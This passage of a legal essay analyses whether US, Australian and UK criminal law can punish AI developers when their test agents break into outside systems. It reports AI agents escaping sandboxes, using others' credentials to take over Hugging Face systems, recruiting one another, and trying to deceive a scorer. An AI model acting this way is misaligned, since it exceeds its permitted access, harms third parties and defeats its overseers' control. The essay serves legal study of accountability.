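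The facts therefore fall between Case B and Case C. Staff knew that agents had escaped their limits and taken over an internal system. But they had mostly seen an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and they had tried to fix the flaw before resuming the tests. Agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone noticing this at the time. If staff had been warned about those credentials, the company would have been much closer to Case C.

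### Anthropic and the Australian websites

Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during testing. According to an article on Mondaq (2026), a website that republishes law firms' commentary, Anthropic found the break-ins when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own test records. Two of the three organizations hadn't detected them. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models that they had no internet access. Its staff therefore appear to have believed during the tests that the models could not reach any real target, and to have learned of the break-ins only afterwards.

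California alleges that OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Reuters reported on September 29 that OpenAI had acknowledged access to Australian government systems. For the Hugging Face case, when OpenAI's staff learned of the access matters more than when it happened. If they knew in June, they resumed hacking tests in July after a warning much like the one in Case C. If they found out during the later review, the Australian access adds nothing to what they knew when the Hugging Face attack began.

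### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means almost any computer on the internet. "Damage" is any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. "Loss" covers a victim's reasonable costs, such as those of investigating an intrusion and restoring data, and revenue lost while a service is down. The main provisions differ in what the offender must have intended.

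| Provision | Act | State of mind about entry | State of mind about harm | Maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Obtaining information through unauthorized access | Intent | None | 1 year; 5 in aggravated cases, such as hacking for profit |
| (a)(4) | Obtaining something of value through unauthorized access that furthers a fraud | Knowledge | Intent to defraud | 5 years |
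| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, code or command that causes damage | No entry required | Intent to cause damage | 10 years with a listed harm, such as $5,000 in losses; otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(B) | Unauthorized access that causes damage | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years with a listed harm; otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(C) | Unauthorized access that causes damage and loss | Intent | None | 1 year |

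The agents in Case B do most of what (a)(2) forbids. They enter a computer that isn't theirs and, if they copy anything, obtain information from it. Copying is enough for (a)(2), even if the owner suffers no damage. But (a)(2) also requires a person who intentionally gained the access, and Case B has no such person.

A fraud charge under (a)(4) fails, as a wire fraud charge does, because no person intended to defraud anyone. The agents' attempts to fool the scorer look a little like fraud, but the agents were trying to deceive OpenAI.

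A prosecutor might find (a)(5)(A) more promising because it does not require unauthorized access. A company that starts an agent arguably causes the transmission of the agent's commands, much as a fraudster causes a message to travel by wire. But the damage must be intentional, and a company that wanted its test to stay in the sandbox did not intend to damage a stranger's computer. Case D has the same problem. The Act allows a life sentence when a violation of (a)(5)(A) knowingly or recklessly causes death, but the prosecutor must first prove intentional damage.

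### Where the recklessness attaches

The Mondaq article argues that the Act "already contains a built-in recklessness standard" in (a)(5)(B). Under this theory, a company that runs a highly capable hacking model with safeguards off and some outside connection may be consciously disregarding a known risk. If that were enough, (a)(5)(B) would cover Case C without a new law.

But the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness applies only to the damage. A typical offender breaks into a hospital's network to look around, knows that this could crash the patient records, and crashes them. If the intruder didn't know of the danger, (a)(5)(C) still applies. Both provisions require the intruder to have entered intentionally.

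A company in Case C's position may well be reckless about both entry and damage, because it knows that its agents have broken into other people's systems and that such intrusions can do harm. A prosecutor could use the warning to prove the second half of (a)(5)(B), but would still have to prove that someone at the company intended the access, and recklessness is not enough to prove intent.

The cases that the Mondaq article cites do not fill this gap. In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991), even though he had not directed the program's later spread or meant it to crash anything. A prosecutor could cite the decision to show that a person can commit the offense through software that runs on its own. But Morris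 had designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had built a sandbox to stop its agents from doing so, however poorly it worked.

*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) has the same limit. Porsche sent its customers' vehicles a software update that allegedly damaged them, and a federal court found that the owner had adequately alleged the intent the Act requires. Porsche had not expected the damage, but it had meant to send the update to those cars.

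Congress also seems to have chosen this result. In 1986 it raised the standard for access from knowledge to intent, and the Senate committee behind the change explained, in a passage the *Morris* court quoted, that it wanted to punish intentional intrusions rather than mistaken, inadvertent or careless ones. To cover Case C, Congress would have to make recklessness enough for the access as well as the damage. It could consider that change alongside proposals such as the AI Agent Accountability Act.

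The recklessness argument still matters for companies that plan such tests. The Mondaq article advises them to record each decision to lower a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can help defend against a charge of recklessness. The same record can also help the prosecution, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and a memo that lists sandbox escape as a danger proves that its author was aware of it. The memo then helps the company only if the precautions it describes were adequate.

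### The civil claim

Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" sue the violator. The Mondaq article describes (g) as a possible route for claims based on recklessness or foreseeability. That seems too optimistic, because the plaintiff must prove a violation of the criminal provisions, including the mental state they require, such as intentional access.

To support a suit under the Act, the violation must also involve one of several listed harms, most commonly losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Subsection (g) also bars suits over the negligent design or manufacture of computer software, which would exclude a claim that OpenAI carelessly built its model or its sandbox. That claim would have to rest on another body of law, such as ordinary negligence, or on the grounds that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has chosen for its own suit.

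Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff, since it had to investigate and repair its systems. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on July 31 that it would not take legal action at that time, The Straits Times reported. He also wanted some way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. Hugging Face could still sue, because the Act allows two years to do so.

### Access without authorization

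The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a license-plate database in exchange for money, although he was allowed to use it only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because that phrase covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, such as particular files or databases, and not misusing information the user is entitled to obtain. The Court described the test as whether a gate is up or down, but did not decide whether contracts and policies count as gates or only technical barriers do.

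The Hugging Face break-in is an easy case under this test. The agents used other people's credentials and exploited flaws to get into private systems that were closed to them. A user who carelessly leaves a password online hasn't authorized anyone else to use it.

Other incidents are less clear. On September 20, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot, according to the California complaint. If that chatbot was open to the public, the agent may not have hacked anyone by using it, even though it had broken out of OpenAI's own restrictions.

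The Justice Department's charging policy requires prosecutors to be prepared to show that the accused knew, at the time of the conduct, the facts that made the entry unauthorized. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson 2026) presents this requirement as part of the law, but it comes from department policy, which does not bind courts, state prosecutors or civil plaintiffs. A later attorney general could change it. Dropping the policy would not make the charge much easier to prove, however, because the word "intentionally" in the Act also suggests that the accused must have known these facts.

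According to OpenAI, nobody there knew until July 20, a week after the intrusion, that its agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems. The policy would therefore block a charge in Case B. It would probably also block one in Case C, unless the warning told staff that this agent was entering a particular system without permission, rather than just describing a general risk.

The legal position changes if someone watches the intrusion and lets it continue. An engineer who sees an agent working through a stranger's server and keeps the run going knows the relevant facts. A prosecutor could argue that the engineer has adopted the access, although the defense would reply that failing to stop the run is only an omission. California's complaint describes a similar situation on September 20. It alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behavior within minutes but that the run continued for two hours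 before human reviewers stepped in. Whether the company knew would then depend on whether anyone had read the alert.

In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritize charges under section 1030 against anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally, including people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. But the order cannot remove an element of the offense. It is also aimed at people who use AI for hacking, so it would not help a prosecutor in Case B, where the company used an agent for something lawful.

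### Replacing the agent with an employee

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested at a Senate hearing in the week of Johnson's article replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in one of the long reports on the summer's events involving OpenAI. He said the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

The test works well for the acts at Hugging Face. If employees had used strangers' passwords, taken over servers and copied private code, they would have met the elements of (a)(2), and probably of (a)(5)(B). The state of mind would also fit, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realized the attack was out of scope, but no person committed the acts.

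The same test gives a different answer for Anthropic. Suppose an employee was told to attack a practice target and assured that there was no internet connection, but broke into a real company because of a configuration error. That employee would have a good defense, because they would not have known the facts that made the access unauthorized. The agents' transcripts could weaken this defense if they showed that the models had realized the targets were real. Ohm's test treats the two companies differently based on what their agents understood, even though both break-ins surprised the people in charge.

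The test's weakness is that an employer's responsibility for its staff does not extend to software. Courts would need a new rule to attribute an agent's conduct, let alone its state of mind, to its developer. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP in a report carried by The Straits Times that courts have not had to deal with nonhuman intent, and he doubts that they are ready to.

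Even if an employee had done what the agent did, it would still be unclear whether the company was guilty. Federal courts generally hold a company responsible for an employee's crime only if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Agents trying to deceive OpenAI's scorer were working against the purpose of its test. A defense lawyer could compare them to an employee who hacks a rival's computer to cheat on a training exam.

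Ohm's approach would give the same result in Case B and Case C, because an employee who breaks into a computer is guilty whether or not someone had warned the employer. This makes it useful for showing what the Act lacks, but less useful for deciding which companies deserve punishment, since it gives no weight to the warning.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, is more cautious. He told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". His doubt fits Case B exactly and, on the reading of (a)(5)(B) above, extends to Case C. He is also unsure that amending the Act would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology neutral. Congress could address that concern by writing a rule that covers any automated system that enters a computer without permission and doesn't mention AI.

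Ryan Calo shares these doubts, but his standard of substantial certainty may make the access element too easy for prosecutors to prove, because the Act requires intent and substantial certainty amounts only to knowledge. His standard would clear the company in Case B. In Case C, the outcome would depend on how specific and reliable the warning was.

### Whether repeated incidents create knowledge

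Some lawyers think the companies can no longer claim ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that after several such incidents another one would be "at a minimum knowing". Only the organization responsible for the first incident could claim that it did not know its agents would behave this way.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK noted that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time California sued. The complaint uses "loss of control" loosely. Most of what it describes would count as unauthorized autonomous acts, and its count includes events that were not successful attacks on anyone.

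Kajunju conflates knowing that agents can break into other systems with knowing that they will. A company that has seen agents do this knows that they can, and it is reckless if it runs them anyway without adequate precautions. Knowing that another break-in will follow requires practical certainty, which past incidents provide only if they happen often enough in similar conditions.

A count of incidents cannot establish this without the number of runs. Suppose each test run independently has a chance *p* of leading to a break-in. The chance of at least one break-in over *n* runs is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent and the company carries out 300 runs, it can be about 95 percent sure that at least one will lead to a break-in, although the chance for any single run is still only 1 percent.

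It is unclear which of these figures should count. A construction firm that puts up hundreds of towers may be nearly certain that some worker will die, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing him. Courts usually judge a defendant's awareness in relation to a particular act. A prosecutor would answer that the developer's act was the whole testing program. This argument is stronger for AI agents than for towers, because a developer can launch thousands of agents at once with a single decision.

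The events of July also show that it is a poor assumption that agents act independently. Once agents found the message board, they recruited one another, and over 90 percent of the 533 active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. A developer that knows its agents coordinate should expect break-ins to be rare across runs but large when they occur. It may still lack practical certainty that the next run will produce one.

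A criminal charge that requires knowledge also needs proof that someone at the accused company was aware of the danger in its own tests. Kajunju's reference to the first organization suggests that one company's incident informs all the others. That is right in a negligence case, because a reasonable developer would read the news and take precautions. In a criminal case, Anthropic would still deny knowing that one of its own test environments was connected to the internet, even though its staff could hardly have missed the reports about Hugging Face.

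Even a company that knew an intrusion would occur would not clearly be guilty under the provisions that cover Case C. The Act requires intentional access, and under the Model Penal Code, knowledge does not satisfy a requirement of purpose. Federal courts, however, have sometimes treated practical certainty as a form of intent. According to the Mondaq article, no court has yet decided how to measure intent under the Act when an AI system causes the intrusion. A warned company in Case C therefore could not be convicted under these provisions if it was merely reckless, but the law is unsettled if it was practically certain that an intrusion would occur.

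Repetition matters more outside the Act. The California Attorney General argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but it also makes it harder for any of these companies to claim later that they did not foresee the problem.

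### What prosecutors have done

As of mid-November 2026, there was no publicly known federal hacking charge against OpenAI or Anthropic, and no publicly known decision against bringing one. The public action has come from state attorneys general, who have mainly used civil law.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI on August 24 over what his office called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The inquiry concerns possible breaches of state consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants a court order against the unsafe practices and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation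 it proves. California's unfair competition law covers unfair business practices as well as unlawful ones, so the state may be able to win without showing that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in. No court has ruled on the claims.

Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a year after approving the company's conversion to a for-profit structure. The department handles both criminal prosecutions and civil enforcement, so the subpoena could lead to either.

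The lack of federal charges only weakly supports Bailey's view. Federal prosecutors seldom announce an investigation before they file charges, and they rarely explain why they have dropped one. The general five-year time limit for federal crimes would also allow a charge over the Hugging Face break-in as late as July 2031.

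## Criminal liability for people and companies that did not intend the crime

A hacking charge over the Hugging Face break-in fails because no person intended the access. But some criminal doctrines hold a person or company liable for what someone else did, and others punish harm that nobody intended. A prosecutor would try these before concluding that the law has a gap.

### Complicity and the innocent agent

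An accomplice is guilty of a crime that someone else commits. Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Accomplice Liability*, requires the accomplice to act "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offense. This covers soliciting the crime, helping with it, or failing to make a proper effort to prevent it despite a legal duty to do so. Washington State requires only knowledge, not purpose, according to Code Publishing's *Liability for conduct of another*. Under either version, the prosecutor must prove that another person committed the offense, even if that person has not been tried.

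In Case A, a technician who cloned the voice to help the fraudster would be an accomplice. Complicity can make others liable only if a human has committed the offense. In Cases B, C and D, there is no one to be an accomplice of, because software is not a person and cannot commit the offense.

The innocent-agent rule looks more promising because it doesn't require a second guilty person. Under the same section of the Code, a person is accountable for an act if, "acting with the kind of culpability that is sufficient" for the offense, they cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do it. An adult who sends a small child into a shop to steal is therefore guilty of the theft. A comment to Guam's version of the rule, reproduced in PolicyRisk, cites a California list of such people that includes children under 14, the mentally ill and those acting under duress.

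An AI agent is a little like the child in the shop. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project, which is developing a theory of crime by autonomous systems, makes the same comparison and treats AI agents as actors that can break the law on purpose but cannot be blamed for it. However, the Code's rule does not cover software because it uses the word "person", which New Jersey copied into its statute (Justia, *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, 2023).

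A prosecutor can treat an AI agent as a tool and doesn't need the innocent-agent rule. In *State v. Ward* (1978), Maryland's highest court described the main offender as someone who commits a crime by his own hand, "by an inanimate agency, or by an innocent human agent". A person who tells an AI agent to break into a bank commits the break-in with software, much as a poisoner kills with poison.

The charge fails on the culpability requirement, whether the agent counts as a tool or as a child. In Case B the company did not want or expect a break-in. In Case C it was reckless, which is enough only for offenses that accept recklessness, and the federal hacking and fraud statutes require more. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) state the rule more strictly, holding that innocent agency requires intending or foreseeing a prohibited result. The Code's wording is more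 flexible because it refers to whatever state of mind the particular offense requires. For a killing, recklessness would be enough, but homicide law already covers a reckless killer without this rule.

### Companies and the people who act for them

American companies have been criminally liable for their employees' acts since at least 1909, when the Supreme Court upheld a federal conviction of the New York Central railroad. Under this rule, known as respondeat superior, courts attribute the employee's state of mind to the company.

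The Model Penal Code makes it harder to convict a company of most serious crimes, because its board or a senior manager must have authorized, committed or "recklessly tolerated" the offense. A company that carried on after a warning, as in Case C, has arguably recklessly tolerated its AI agents' break-ins. But the Code defines a company's agent as a director, officer, employee or other "person" authorized to act for it, which seems to exclude an AI agent. What management tolerated must also be an offense, and the break-in in Case C is not an offense by anyone.

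Some courts go further and combine what different employees know, a theory called collective knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law requires for large withdrawals. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew.

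The theory could matter a good deal for AI developers. At OpenAI, one team noticed agents reaching the internet in May, and responders discovered the takeover of the package service in July. If nobody at a company puts such facts together, no individual has consciously disregarded the whole risk, but the company, on this theory, knew of it. Collective knowledge can turn what looks like Case B into Case C.

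Other courts have resisted combining employees' knowledge in this way. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government add together the innocent knowledge of several employees to prove that a contractor had knowingly submitted false claims. That was a civil case, and the objection is stronger in a criminal one, because recklessness means that someone saw the risk and went ahead, while combined knowledge shows only what the company could have worked out. Combined knowledge also can't prove intent, which the hacking charge requires.

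The law may already make it easier to attribute an AI system's conduct to people than these cases suggest. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have always inferred, imputed or even invented intent where an institution needed it. They describe an AI system as a "non-personal" agent whose conduct the law can already attribute to human principals through the rules on agency, employment, electronic contracts and corporations. This is persuasive for contracts, where a company can be bound by a deal that its software made. In criminal law it is better read as a proposal, since respondeat superior still requires an offense by a human employee or representative.

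The Law Commission of England and Wales, the official body that reviews English law, takes the more cautious view in *AI and the Law* (2025). A company in England or Wales is generally guilty only if the law can attribute a natural person's acts and state of mind to it. The Commission imagines an AI system that handles all of a company's messages to investors, with nobody checking them, and learns that lies bring in more money. To convict the company of the relevant English offense, the prosecutor must show that it knowingly or recklessly made a false statement to induce an investment.

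Because this offense requires only recklessness, it could cover a version of Case C that American wire fraud does not. A senior manager who had heard that the system lied but left it running might well be reckless. A court would still have to accept that the company "made" statements no human wrote, which the Commission assumes for the sake of the example.

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would remove the human link. As Slabe describes the proposal, a company that controls an AI system and benefits from what it does would be liable for the system's conduct as if the system were an employee. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then have no bearing on its guilt. That is also true when the offender is a human employee, so the objection applies to respondeat superior in general. Slabe's objection about state of mind is more specific to machines. Diamantis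 would infer the state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, and a single break-in may not form a pattern.

The control and benefit conditions also limit the reach of a rule designed for software that acts like an employee. In Cases B and C, the company controls the agent and has set it to work on a lawful task. In Case D, the rule no longer applies, because the system has escaped and its developer gains nothing from what it does.

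### Reckless manslaughter and negligent homicide

Homicide law comes closest to covering Case D because it applies regardless of how the victim died. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly causing a death is manslaughter, and negligently causing one is negligent homicide. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone intended an intrusion or a fraud, or fit the machine's behavior to a list of forbidden acts.

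The charge would rest on a human decision, such as starting the system in a weak sandbox or giving it access to the internet. When making that decision, the person must have consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death. Knowing that the system might escape is not enough unless the person also saw that an escaped system could kill. The Code sets no percentage for "substantial". A one-in-six chance of death makes Russian roulette reckless, and a much smaller chance might be enough when thousands of lives are at stake and the reason for taking the risk is poor.

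Evidence of awareness may be easier to find at an AI developer than at most companies. Slabe notes that OpenAI's account of the July break-in called it a "warning shot". Slabe also notes that, by the laboratories' safety standards, their models are getting close to being able to help someone make biological or chemical weapons. A prosecutor could read such passages to a jury. The defense would reply that believing AI may be dangerous in general is different from being aware that a particular test might kill someone.

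The prosecutor must also prove a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would have done in the same position, which is harder. If every leading developer runs similar tests with similar precautions, the defendant can cite the others' practices as a defense. A jury can still find a whole industry's practices grossly unsafe, but it has no settled standard for containing AI systems to guide it.

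Causation is the other difficulty in Case D, because so much machine activity lies between the developer's decision and the deaths. The Law Commission expects defendants to argue that an AI system's unpredicted behavior is an intervening cause that breaks the chain of causation. That argument usually works best when the intervention is another person's free choice. A machine is closer to a fire or an escaped animal, so the question becomes whether the harm was the kind the defendant had risked. The Model Penal Code also does not hold the defendant liable for a result too remote or accidental to have a just bearing on guilt. That exception is more likely to cover a death that came about in a way nobody had imagined than one that followed from a risk the staff had written down.

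The felony murder doctrine makes a felon liable for deaths caused in the course of the crime, without proof of recklessness. Abbott and Sarch discuss thieves who use an AI system to steal currency and, without foreseeing it, bring down an electrical grid. If people die, the attempted theft may support a murder charge. But the doctrine requires that someone committed the first felony, so it extends liability in misuse cases like Case A and does not apply in Case D.

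### Ford, Uber and PG&E

Prosecutors have tried to convict companies over deaths that nobody intended. In *State v. Ford Motor Co.*, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people in 1978. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, prosecutors argued that executives knew of a design flaw and disregarded it to save money. A jury acquitted Ford in 1980, which the guide takes as a sign of how hard such convictions are to obtain.

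The verdict is weaker evidence than it looks because the jury did not have to decide whether designing and selling the Pinto was reckless. Indiana had only recently changed the statute, so the charge depended largely on whether Ford had been reckless in failing to fix the car or warn its owners during the 41 days before the crash. Case D could raise a similar problem if a legislature acted only after the system had escaped.

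The closest case to one involving an AI system is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The board blamed the operator's inattention and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators as contributing causes.

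Uber had also received a warning five days before the crash, when Robbie Miller, a manager in its self-driving unit, emailed executives that the cars were routinely in accidents. The email became public in December 2018. In March 2019, the county attorney handling the case announced that she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offense of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

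The Tempe crash resembles Case C with a death added. A company kept running its system after being warned, and the only person charged was the one who could have braked. The case shows how readily a human who is present is blamed, but it doesn't establish that Uber was innocent, because the decision not to charge the company was one prosecutor's and no court reviewed it. In Case D nobody is in that position, so a prosecutor would have to charge the people who made the earlier decisions, the company, or no one.

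In November 2018 a worn hook broke on an old transmission tower owned by PG&E, California's largest utility, and dropped a live line, starting the Camp Fire. The fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people by the official count. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. The court fined the company about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed. Prosecutors did not charge any individuals.

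The PG&E case is the best evidence that an existing offense can fit a loss of control. Nobody at PG&E wanted a fire, and once it had started, the company could not stop it. The fire killed people miles away, along a path that depended on wind and terrain. Those deaths were still manslaughter under California law because the company was at fault for how it had maintained the power line beforehand. A developer that recklessly released an AI system and lost control of it could face a similar charge if people died.

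The comparison has limits. PG&E pleaded guilty, so no jury tested the case. It also operated under detailed duties to inspect and maintain its equipment, and the industry knew that falling power lines start fires. The victims died within hours or days. An AI developer would have more room to argue each of these points. A careful developer would have a complete defense, since causing a death without recklessness or criminal negligence is not a homicide offense.

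Homicide law also does not apply unless someone dies. The break-ins in Cases B and C injured no one, so manslaughter, which might cover the gravest harm, does not cover them. Manslaughter therefore refutes the broadest form of the earlier numbered argument, that no offense applies to loss of control, but it leaves many cases uncovered.

### Public-welfare offenses and responsible officers

Legislatures have created public-welfare offenses for some dangerous products, such as food and drugs, whose dangers the seller can check but the buyer can't. Prosecutors can secure a conviction for these offenses without proving that anyone died or what anyone's state of mind was. The US Supreme Court has twice upheld the convictions of senior managers for such offenses under the federal food and drug law.

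In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a drug company had shipped mislabeled and substandard products. The jury convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, but not the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that Congress could place the burden on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Its president had delegated sanitation to others. The Court held that he was guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, but it allowed a defense for officers who were powerless to prevent or correct a violation.

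This responsible corporate officer doctrine is a fairly close match for autonomous systems. Slabe describes these as convictions over what employees had done, but in *Park* rats contaminated the food. The law forbade a condition, contaminated food held for sale, and liability depended on who had the power to prevent it. A statute could similarly forbid a condition in AI systems, such as running an agent with hacking skills on a machine connected to the internet. The officer in charge of testing would then be liable even if no one had intended the connection.

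No general statute of that kind exists for AI. The food and drug law does cover medical devices, including some software, so an executive might already be criminally liable for a defective diagnostic system. It does not cover Cases B, C and D. The powerlessness defense would also complicate Case D. An officer cannot stop a system that has escaped but could have prevented the escape, so the prosecutor would have to charge the earlier failure.

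Courts limit strict criminal liability by presuming that Congress meant to require a guilty mind. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing an unregistered machine gun because the trial judge had not required proof that the man knew his rifle could fire automatically. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the Court took its severe penalty, up to ten years in prison, as a sign that Congress had not meant to punish people who did not know what their guns could do.

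Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, an offense carries absolute liability only if the legislature plainly intended it, and absolute liability generally reduces the offense to a violation, which carries no prison term. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts. Fines of that size would not change how a frontier developer runs its tests, and a legislature that wanted serious penalties would probably have to require proof of fault.

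Courts have still allowed prison sentences, though. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, two egg-company executives whose products had spread salmonella. Their convictions didn't require proof that they knew the eggs were contaminated. The judges disagreed about whether the sentences rested on personal fault, so it is unclear whether the doctrine allows prison without it.

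### Company fault in Australia and the United Kingdom

Other countries have tried to judge a company as an organization instead of looking for one guilty employee. Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a prosecutor prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness through its "corporate culture", which means an attitude, policy, rule or practice within the company. The company is at fault if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offense, or if it failed to create a culture that required compliance with the law. A record of ignored alerts would therefore be relevant evidence.

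This would help a prosecutor in Case C, who would not have to prove what any executive was thinking. But the culture test covers only the mental element. Under the Code, the act itself must still be committed by an employee, agent or officer working within the scope of the job. An AI system is none of these on an ordinary reading, so a break-in by software still has no offender. Prosecutors have seldom used the culture test even when the offender was human.

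*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) draws on a related Australian idea called systems intentionality, which treats a company's systems and processes as evidence of its state of mind. Under this idea, a technology company with a poor safety culture and no proper testing would be reckless even if no single person foresaw the harm. The paper presents this as an existing standard in Australian corporate law, but it is mainly a scholarly theory associated with the law professor Elise Bant. The paper accepts that applying it to AI agents would require changes to civil and criminal law.

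Poor safeguards also do not always show recklessness. A company may test badly because it never thought about the danger, which is only negligence. A court that treats every weak safety program as reckless ignores the difference between the two patrons in the rooftop example.

The United Kingdom instead makes it an offense for a company to fail to prevent certain crimes. Parliament created such offenses for bribery in 2010 and for helping tax evaders in 2017. Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* added one for fraud, which took effect on September 1, 2025, according to the Law Society's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*. A large organization is guilty if an associate commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or its clients, even if no senior manager knew. It has a defense if it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent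 fraud or that it was reasonable to have none.

These offenses still require someone to commit the underlying crime. Section 199 applies when "a person who is associated with the body" commits a fraud offense. The Law Society quotes official guidance that lists an employee, agent, subsidiary or other associated person, where "agent" means a representative with legal standing. A chatbot that deceives customers does not commit fraud, because it lacks the dishonest state of mind the offense requires. If an AI system tricked an employee out of a password, the company would be no more liable under section 199 than under American wire fraud law.

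Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company can be convicted without any individual being found guilty. The company commits the offense if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The prosecutor does not need to prove what any manager was thinking.

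| Rule | Whose act counts | How the company is at fault | Must a person commit the underlying crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | An employee or representative, on the job and partly for the company's benefit | Through that person's state of mind, or in some courts the staff's combined knowledge | Yes |
| Australia, Criminal Code | An employee, agent or officer | Through the board, a senior manager or the corporate culture | Yes |
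| UK, section 196 (economic crimes) | A senior manager acting within their authority | Through that manager's state of mind | Yes |
| UK, section 199 (fraud) | An associate | By lacking reasonable procedures, which the company must disprove | Yes |
| UK, corporate manslaughter | The organization, through how it runs its activities | By a gross breach of a duty of care | No |

Corporate manslaughter fits Case D better than anything in American law except perhaps the statute used against PG&E. It applies to companies incorporated anywhere, if the fatal harm occurs in the United Kingdom. The difficulty is that a court must decide, under the law of negligence, whether a developer owes a duty of care to strangers whom its escaped system might kill. The offense also requires a death.

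Slabe wants to keep the structure of section 199 but remove the requirement of a human associate. Under his version, a company that developed and deployed an AI system would be liable if the system's conduct caused serious harm, unless the company proved that it took reasonable precautions. He counts internal use as deployment, so the offense would cover a test like OpenAI's. It would apply to both Case B and Case C, and the outcome would depend on the company's precautions. His need to propose a new crime supports the view that existing British offenses require human wrongdoing.

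### Punishing the AI system

If no human meets the elements of the offense, the remaining candidate for criminal liability is the AI system. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal law scholar, has argued since 2010 that the law should punish an AI system whenever it meets all the elements of a crime. He sees "no substantive legal difference" between convicting a corporation and convicting a machine, since neither has a body or a conscience. Ying Hu, another legal scholar, makes a narrower case for holding robots criminally liable if they can make morally significant decisions, explain them to people and act without immediate supervision.

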